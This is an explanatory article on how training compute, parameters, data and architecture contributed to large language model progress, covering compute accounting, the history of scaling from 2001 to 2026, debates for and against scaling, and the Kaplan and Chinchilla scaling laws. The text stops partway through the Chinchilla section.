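# Scale, Training Compute and Architecture in the Development of Large Language Models

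## What do scale and training compute mean?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a passage continues. It processes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next piece. It can write an essay, answer a question or produce working code by picking one piece, adding it to the passage and predicting again. These models improved greatly between 2018 and 2026, while their developers used far more computing power to train them and also changed how they designed and trained them. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from each. The disagreement is harder to follow because people use "scale" for at least three different quantities.

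### Tokens, parameters and loss

Researchers call the pieces of text *tokens*. A token may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their 16.2 billion words of text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

A model turns input tokens into probabilities for the next token through layers of arithmetic, nearly all of it multiplication and addition. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Most are weights, multipliers that set how strongly one value influences another. During training, the model predicts a token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more probable. In practice,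 it does this for a large batch of tokens at a time. GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had 175 billion parameters and was trained with a full batch size of 3.2 million tokens.

The standard score for prediction is the *loss*. For one token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. For a whole text, it is the average over all tokens. If a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. Raising *e* to that power gives the *perplexity*, which here is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The loss is therefore the natural logarithm of the perplexity, and lower is better for both.

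According to OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the models gave the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47 percent.

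All three figures come from one test text, OpenAI's own code, so they cannot be compared with a loss on another text. On the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English long used for such tests, Brown and colleagues reported a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3, against a previous best of 35.8. That result does not show whether GPT-3 would beat GPT-3.5 on code. The loss also cannot fall to zero, because no reader could predict every token with certainty, and OpenAI does not know the lowest value it could reach.

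### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far describes *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. In *post-training*, which follows, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to a high score. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that can carry out long tasks.

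Loss does not measure the effect of this second stage. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in a December 2026 post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that pretraining loss measures how well the raw model compresses text, not what reinforcement learning later teaches it about science problems or code (Kaplan, 2026). He still calls it an excellent research tool. OpenAI adds that reasoning step by step in writing greatly increases what a model can do but does not change its perplexity.

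Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. A model has "GPT-4-level performance" if it scores about as well as the original GPT-4 of March 2023 on the same tests, regardless of how much computing went into it.

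### Three quantities called scale

When someone calls a model "bigger", they may mean that it has more parameters, that it trained on more tokens, or that its training took more arithmetic. Researchers call the amount of arithmetic *training compute* and count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. Kaplan and colleagues grouped all three quantities under "scale", but they don't always increase together. The figures below come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Google developed LaMDA, and DeepMind developed Gopher and Chinchilla.

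| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on about four times as many tokens, so the two runs used almost the same compute. Gopher is the largest model in the table by parameter count but one of the smaller ones by training tokens. Researchers determine by experiment how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens, and they call the division with the lowest loss *compute-optimal*.

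### Counting operations

The compute column follows from the other two by a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from counting the operations per parameter for each token during training. In the forward pass, which makes the prediction, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the training program calculates how the loss would change with each weight, so that it can adjust the weights, and how the loss would change with each of a layer's inputs, so that it can carry the calculation back to the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four, for a total of about six.

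Brown and colleagues calculated GPT-3's training compute by multiplying its 174.6 billion parameters by the 300 billion tokens processed in training, then by six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The 300 billion tokens include repeats. Training went through Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens 3.4 times but covered less than half of the 410 billion tokens of filtered web pages.

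The formula leaves out some of the computation in *Transformers*, the network design used by GPT-3 and nearly all its successors. In a Transformer, each token's representation draws on those of earlier tokens through an operation called attention. Part of the computation for attention grows with the length of the passage, even if the number of parameters stays the same. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a model for writing code, derives this part as 6 × passage length × layer width × number of layers, per token. With GPT-3's 2,048-token passages, width of 12,288 and 96 layers, it adds about 1.4 percent to the formula's total, so it can be ignored. If the same network trained on passages 64 times as long, it would add nearly 90 percent.

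Some models don't use all their parameters on every token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so Epoch AI, which keeps a database of notable AI models, leaves the inactive experts out of the formula. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are used on any one token, needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 100 billion. Brown and colleagues made the same kind of correction for T5, a Google model in two halves. Only one half processes any given token, so they estimated 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for training the 11-billion-parameter version on a trillion tokens, half of what the plain formula gives.

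### Counting chip time

Many developers publish neither parameters nor tokens. Outsiders can then start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieved, which is less than one because chips wait for memory and for one another. Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50 percent for large runs. Its example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. The V100 performs up to 125 trillion operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Multiplying these figures together at 30 percent utilisation gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

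Researchers can check each method against the other. Brown and colleagues also used V100 chips for GPT-3. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP would take 58,000 to 97,000 chip-days, or two to three months on a thousand V100s.

When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to estimating compute from hardware, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. That guess adds a modest error, but not knowing the chips or the training duration adds a larger one. Epoch AI considers estimates based on reported details accurate to within a factor of three either way. It puts GPT-4, whose hardware outsiders know only from secondhand reports, in its least certain class, with a factor of about 31 either way.

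Compute figures are easy to misread because units and counting methods vary. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP per second measures speed, but writers often use "FLOPs" for both. Older papers give compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, which halves the total.

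Rahman, Owen and You (2024) estimated in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that a training run of 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. Epoch AI estimates that the first Transformer, a 2017 translation system, took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, which means GPT-3 took about 45,000 times as much. Estimates for GPT-4 are near 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth since then has been slower than that history might suggest. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on Kaplan's post.

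### The final run and the rest of development

All these figures describe the *final training run*, which produced the version a company released. Before that run, a developer uses a good deal of compute to try out ideas on small models, run larger rehearsals to catch problems, generate artificial training data, and train some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6 percent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 percent of $216 million at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

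The exact percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press accounts of investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year, and it had to assume that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. The percentages also measure spending, and the final run's share of the computation is probably higher because experiments leave chips idle more often. Even so, a final run would have to be several times more efficient than the experiments to account for most of OpenAI's total computation.

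Companies use their chips both for research and development and for serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025.

Comparing the compute used in two final training runs leaves out the experiments that taught developers how to improve the later one. Some of the improvement that looks like pure ingenuity therefore came from compute that the comparison didn't count.

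### Scale or architecture

GPT-3 is the best evidence for the extreme view that scale did everything and design hardly mattered, but even GPT-3 combined greater scale with changes in method. It had more than 100 times the parameters of its predecessor, GPT-2, was trained on 14 times as much text, and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on the model, says participants found it remarkable that such abilities came "merely from scaling model and training data size". The architecture, meaning the layout of the network's layers and connections, was almost the same as GPT-2's, apart from an attention pattern in alternate layers that required less computation. But Brown and colleagues also changed the data by filtering web pages for similarity to high-quality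 sources, removing duplicates and sampling the better collections more often.

Two cases from 2025 count against scale as the whole explanation for progress. GPT-4.5 was a very large pretrained model, and many saw it as a disappointment. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, quotes the Epoch AI analyst Josh You as believing that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate. These cases give weaker support to the opposite extreme, the view that better designs caused the progress and larger computers merely accompanied it, because better data or better post-training would produce the same pattern.

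More compute and better methods can both contribute to progress, and their contributions can be measured on one scale. *Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method, including architecture, that reach the same performance with less training compute. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by that gain in efficiency. If a developer uses ten times as much compute as before, and its new methods need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Because the two factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives about two thirds to compute and one third to method.

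The division assumes that the methods would have helped equally at any size, but some are *scale-dependent improvements*, meaning changes of method whose benefit grows with training compute. Such a change might reduce the compute needed for a small run by a tenth and for a large run by half. A developer who never trained the large model would hardly notice the improvement. The extra saving on the large run depends on both the method and the size, so no formula can attribute it to one or the other.

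## When did scale become a central concern?

Researchers knew that language systems improve with more data long before any company based its plans on this. Writers who date the start of the scaling era usually pick 2001, 2017 or 2020. In 2001 two Microsoft researchers found that simple programs kept improving as their training text grew to a billion words. In 2017 a team at the Chinese search company Baidu showed that the improvement follows a regular curve. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which it built in the expectation that such a curve would hold.

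### More text, 1976 to 2009

The general idea goes back at least to 1976, when the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote the essay "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence". The blog New Savanna quotes a researcher who spent months at Oxford designing networks by hand, only for a simple system with far more pretraining compute to beat them in early 2021. The researcher later found the same lesson in Moravec's essay. But at the turn of the century, most language researchers were still tuning and comparing programs on a million words or fewer, as Banko and Brill (2001) noted in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*.

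Banko and Brill wanted to build a better grammar checker. Developing new algorithms and features looked expensive, so they first tried giving existing methods much more text. They tested these methods on choosing between words that writers confuse, such as *then* and *than* or *principal* and *principle*. They replaced each such word with a marker, and the program had to restore the right one from the surrounding words. Nobody had to label the answers by hand, because well-edited text already contains them.

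In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill collected a billion words to train programs to choose between commonly confused words, a thousand times more text than anyone had used for this problem. They trained four simple learning programs on growing portions of it and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training text. Each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount, and accuracy was still rising at a billion words. In one set of runs, accuracy on *then* and *than* rose from 96.2 percent with a million words to 98.8 percent with a billion, which removed two thirds of the errors. For *among* and *between*, it rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent.

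Combining several programs' answers by vote helped when the training text was small, but it added little beyond a million words and lowered accuracy on the largest training sets. Banko and Brill advised researchers to put more effort into building larger annotated collections and less into comparing methods on small ones.

The difficulty was annotation. When programs labeled new text themselves, accuracy on the two word pairs tested rose for a while and then fell. The 2002 paper *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* tested the claim on a simpler quantity, the frequency of single words. Most estimates stabilized within a billion words, but some did not.

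Next-word prediction avoids the annotation problem, because the next word in any text is the answer. Google used this in its machine translation systems, which relied partly on an *n-gram* model. Such a model counts how often each short run of words occurs and scores a sentence by those counts. In 2005 Franz Och, who had joined Google the year before, showed a workshop audience a bar chart of translation quality against the number of training words. Each doubling of the text improved quality by the same amount, and the last bar stood for well over a trillion words. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), one of whom was there, describe established academics in the audience panicking about their grant applications and doctoral students despairing over their dissertations.

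Brants, Popat and colleagues published the method in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007). They trained on up to 2 trillion tokens and stored up to 300 billion n-grams, or runs of words. Their scoring rule, "Stupid Backoff", was deliberately crude. If a run of words had never occurred in the training data, the program looked up a shorter run and multiplied its score by a fixed discount, without ensuring that the scores formed proper probabilities.

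Google's model was trained on two trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as GPT-3 processed in training, but it had nothing like GPT-3's abilities. It was a table of short word sequences, so it could not keep track of a parenthesis opened twenty words earlier, however much text was used to build it. More text was enough to win translation contests, but a general assistant also required a different kind of model.

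By 2009 Google's researchers had turned the experience into a general principle. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) compared the Brown Corpus, a carefully prepared collection of a million English words, with the trillion-word collection Google had released in 2006. The newer collection was in some ways a step backwards, because it came from unfiltered web pages and was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences. The paper's first lesson was to use the large-scale data that exists "rather than hoping for annotated data that isn't available". In the post announcing the article, Pereira told researchers to give up pursuing "extremely elegant theories" and embrace complexity.

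This first race for scale faded within a few years. Further gains required doubling the text, which meant doubling the hardware or waiting for chips to improve, so well-funded groups looked for quicker gains elsewhere. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware convincingly won the annual contest for translation into English, thanks to an efficient program for storing n-grams. Neural networks then displaced the whole approach. Saphra and colleagues conclude that scale beats expert knowledge wherever data is plentiful, but that the advantage of the best-equipped groups does not last. Their second conclusion rests on a single precedent, and the hardware gap in 2005 was far smaller than the one GPT-3 opened.

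### A regular curve

Neural language models became large in the mid-2010s. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google trained recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward, on a standard dataset of about a billion words. Their best single network cut perplexity from the earlier system's 51.3 to 30.0 with a twentieth of the parameters, so the gain came from better design as well as from a large network and a lot of text.

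In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) studied more generally how error falls as the training set grows. The Baidu team trained neural networks for translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In all four, error followed a *power law*, meaning that each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. That percentage depends on the exponent, or steepness, of the curve. An exponent of 0.1 would cut error by about 7 percent per doubling, and an exponent of 0.3 by about 19 percent.

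Och's chart had shown regular gains twelve years earlier, but only for one task and one system. The Baidu result made the regularity look like a property of neural networks in general. A developer who knows the curve can use small runs to estimate how well a large one will perform. Hestness and colleagues pointed this out and recommended using the curves to guide the design of computing systems, though they had no theory to explain the values of the exponents.

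### How fast training compute grew

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its main chart ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, and compute rose more than 300,000-fold between them. If compute had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, it would have grown sevenfold.

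AlexNet trained for five or six days on two consumer graphics cards, using about 0.006 petaflop/s-days of compute, while AlphaGo Zero used nearly 2,000. Faster chips explain part of the increase, but it happened mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. In an addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

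Amodei and Hernandez listed recent advances that had needed very little compute, and they did not say that compute was everything. The first Transformer, for example, used about 1/20,000 of the compute that went into AlphaGo Zero.

The 3.4-month pace did not last. GPT-3, in 2020, took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier, while the trend implied several hundred times as much. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2022) used a larger set of systems and found slower growth. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after it. They also identified a third era, beginning in late 2015, with a separate group of very large models, mostly from companies. These started with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, then grew more slowly than the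 field as a whole, doubling about every ten months.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in the training compute of frontier models at 4.8 times a year since 2020, a doubling about every five months.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1959 to 2012 | about 2 years | 1.4× |
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 months | about 10× |
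| Sevilla and colleagues | before 2010 | about 20 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010 to 2022 | about 6 months | 4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | late 2015 to 2022 | about 10 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | since 2020 | about 5 months | 4.8× |

About a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI thinks runs are unlikely to last much longer than a year. If runs stopped getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster to keep the same pace. Some have already fallen behind it. If compute grew 4.8 times a year from the estimate for GPT-4 in March 2023, a frontier run would use more than 2 × 10^27 operations by March 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a twentieth of that.

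Companies' total stocks of chips have kept growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. A developer with a million H100s could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time.

### From GPT-1 to the race of 2023

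OpenAI's GPT-1, from June 2018, had 117 million parameters and was trained on unpublished books. GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the text.

Amodei, who worked on these models and now runs Anthropic, thinks the breadth of the training text mattered as much as the amount. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled that models trained on a narrow range of text did not generalise well to other kinds, and that this changed when OpenAI trained on a broad sample of the internet. He remembers that when he gave GPT-2 a list of house prices and floor areas, it continued the pattern, a rough form of linear regression it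 had not been taught.

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published formulas that predicted a language model's loss from its size, data and compute. GPT-3 followed in May, and its loss was close to what the earlier trend predicted. The best-known commentary at the time was *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. Gwern had expected the curves to start bending at around 100 billion parameters, and thought the main news was that they had not.

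Most researchers were not impressed by the GPT-3 paper at first. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalled "no fanfare" and a consensus that the paper was a disappointment, a huge expense for moderate gains on benchmarks. Within six months of its release, the paper had won a best-paper award, and people who had tried the model were writing about what it could do. By May 2022, Google had built LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind had built Gopher and Chinchilla, and Facebook was releasing OPT, a model the size of GPT-3. Gwern is an advocate of scaling and may not be impartial about how the paper was received, but these models are publicly documented.

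In the same post, Gwern wrongly predicted that the largest companies would keep their models away from the public for fear of embarrassment. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity pushed Google into merging its two AI laboratories and building a competitor. In later notes on *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern calls this the "Sputnik moment" and the most important thing the forecast got wrong. Gwern had also inferred from DeepMind's Chinchilla results that PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would be the largest model to use all its parameters on every token.

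By early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reportedly trying to raise trillions of dollars for chips. Palazzolo and Gardizy, in *The Most Exciting Thing About Altman's Chip Dream*, interpreted the plan as a bet that a shortage of servers was the only obstacle to superhuman AI, a view they called "far from universally accepted".

### 2001, 2017 or 2020

Language researchers arguably had clear evidence in 2001 that scale helps, but that year is a poor date for the start of a scaling strategy, because Banko and Brill asked for bigger annotated collections and Google's n-gram race ended without a lasting change in direction.

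Hestness and colleagues at Baidu have a better claim than OpenAI to discovering scaling laws, because they had published power laws for four fields, including language modelling, by December 2017. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that a group at OpenAI, including his later co-founders at Anthropic, was among the first to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. OpenAI added a formula for compute, fitted it to Transformers, and then spent millions of dollars acting on its prediction.

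Scale became OpenAI's main strategy in 2020, and the rest of the industry followed. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to match GPT-3 but did not believe in scaling as OpenAI did. Gwern inferred this as an outsider from what the companies had published, and it did not describe them for long, because both had joined the race to scale by 2022.

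### The case for scale

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the most quoted statement of the idea in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a year before GPT-3. He argued that general methods that use computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin", because computing keeps getting much cheaper. The compute available hardly changes during a typical project, so adding expert knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, the handmade parts get in the way of methods that could use the cheaper compute.

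Sutton cited four fields where this had happened. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech-recognition contest, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only search and learning, the two methods that keep improving as compute grows.

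"The Bitter Lesson" explains well why methods built on handmade knowledge lost, but it does not imply that any large network will work. Sutton chose examples in which one general method had already won, and did not say how many others had failed first. Researchers still had to find a network that could use the compute.

Gwern extended the argument to intelligence as a whole. Under the *strong scaling hypothesis*, once researchers have a network design that scales, such as the attention used in Transformers, they can simply train larger versions and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. Gwern contrasted this with DeepMind's "weak" version, in which large networks are necessary but people must still invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind and then combine the parts.

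The argument concerns what a model still has to learn as its predictions improve. Gwern measured prediction in bits per character, which is loss calculated with base-2 logarithms and averaged over characters instead of tokens. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. Sentences begin to make sense at about 2 bits, and a person doing the same task gets close to 0.7. The remaining errors are rare and hard to correct. Guessing *he* or *she* at random, instead of always choosing the right pronoun, adds less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake. Gwern argued that to predict the characters that are still difficult, a model has to learn facts, causes and other people's intentions, because nothing simpler will predict them.

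Gwern also gave reasons for doubt. Learning the necessary skills might take more text than exists, or the network might go on memorising surface facts forever. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern otherwise, but the essay overstates part of this evidence. It puts GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concludes that the loss had halved. The first figure is in bits, but the second comes from an OpenAI formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural-log units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter.

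Amodei's account puts the idea earlier. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview he said that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It held that clever new techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a great deal:

- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- how long training lasts
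- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or winning a reward
- two further items to do with keeping the arithmetic stable, so that training runs smoothly

The date is uncertain, because Amodei also said he wrote it when GPT-1 had just come out, which would be mid-2018. He said he was only about 50 percent confident when he first saw language models scale in 2019. For the question of scale against method, the list matters more than the date, because compute, data quantity and training time are amounts, while the other four items are choices that a developer can get right or wrong. Even this early case for scale depended on good choices about data and training.

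Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the ideas for large neural networks already existed and that the field had lacked data, compute and, above all, conviction. Conviction explains why OpenAI acted on evidence that Baidu and Google also had.

### The case against

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that scaling moves human ingenuity elsewhere without removing it. The networks that won in computer vision work because people designed their first layers to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the training regime and collect and label the examples. One such network, trained for autonomous driving, mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign. Brooks wrote that no person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red.

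Part of this dispute is about how to classify design choices. Sutton acknowledged that modern networks use "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances" but still counted them as a victory for general methods. Brooks counted these choices as human knowledge. GPT-3 fits both descriptions, since its architecture was general but its developers carefully filtered and weighted its training text.

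Brooks also raised objections that do not depend on definitions. He argued that people learn from a handful of examples while networks need millions, that progress in single chips was slowing, that the carbon footprint was growing, and that the cost of training was moving beyond individuals and even large university departments. He was right about access, but the slowdown in chips did not stop training runs from growing, because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer.

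In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an article from March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, unlike laws of physics, and that they measure next-word prediction, not understanding or truthfulness. He recommended combining neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. His description of the laws is correct, and Hestness and colleagues had said themselves that theory did not explain their curves. But GPT-4 came out a year later and clearly outperformed its predecessors, so the wall in his title had not appeared by then.

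Some people close to the technology shared the doubt. The LessWrong forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. They would get better at producing text that looked like abstract reasoning, but "little will come of it". OpenAI's recent results in mathematics contradict that forecast, although the models behind such results also went through reinforcement learning, which GPT-3 did not.

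Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that scaling is not enough, because a system that only predicts tokens cannot represent continuous data such as video well and has no proper means of searching for a plan. He proposed networks that predict abstract representations of what will happen next. On this view, more compute is useful only after the architecture changes.

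Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led research at Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. She points to small recent models that beat much larger ones from a year or two before. These results are good evidence against judging a model by its parameter count, but weaker evidence against the importance of compute, because developers trained many of the small models on far more text per parameter and the experiments that produced the better methods also used compute.

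Sutton himself may not agree with the people who quote him. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, raised the objection with Amodei that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei granted that there is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of tokens and people never see that many words. He answered in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that pretraining lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a network starts from random numbers and a child's brain does not. He also said that reinforcement learning now shows the same steady gains with longer training that pretraining did.

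Sutskever has changed his emphasis the most. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field had returned to an age of discovery. A year later he told Patel that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025, with an age of research before and after it. He no longer thought that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything by itself. By then he was running Safe Superintelligence, a new company with much less compute than OpenAI and so with its own reason to favour ideas. He still expected the new age of research to need big computers, which he said would be the difference from the old one.

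## How does performance change with model size, data and compute?

Researchers can roughly estimate how much another hundredfold increase in scale would improve a model by using *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's loss from its parameters, training tokens and training compute. A developer can usually afford a very large run only once, so it trains many small models, fits a formula to their losses and extrapolates. The same formula shows how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text. The two best-known studies, from OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022, differ greatly on the best split.

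### The 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Their parameter counts left out the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers that the network can work with. When only one quantity held a model back, the loss followed a power law in that quantity:

- loss ∝ N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters
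- loss ∝ D^−0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- loss ∝ C^−0.050, where C is training compute, divided well between size and text

The exponents are small, so returns diminish quickly. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, about a million. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A network with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer network of similar size. The laws are specific to Transformers, since LSTMs, an older recurrent design, predicted tokens late in a passage less well.

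Kaplan and colleagues then suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that as compute C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In their runs, larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens, so they recommended training a very large model and stopping when its loss was still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. They assumed that researchers usually trained to within 2 percent of that level, and estimated that stopping at 10 percent instead would take 2.7 times the parameters but 65 percent less compute to reach the same loss.

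According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), this law helped determine the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Over the next two years, models grew from 175 billion parameters to 530 billion, while most developers kept the training text at around 300 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. If the training text grows as slowly as they advised, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though the scale could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also speculated that 1.7 might be close to the loss of a perfect predictor.

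### DeepMind's three estimates

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) revisited how best to split compute between model size and training data. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute.

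One method used training curves. The team trained each model size for four different lengths, plotted loss against compute, and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The size of these models and the number of tokens they were trained on both grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute.

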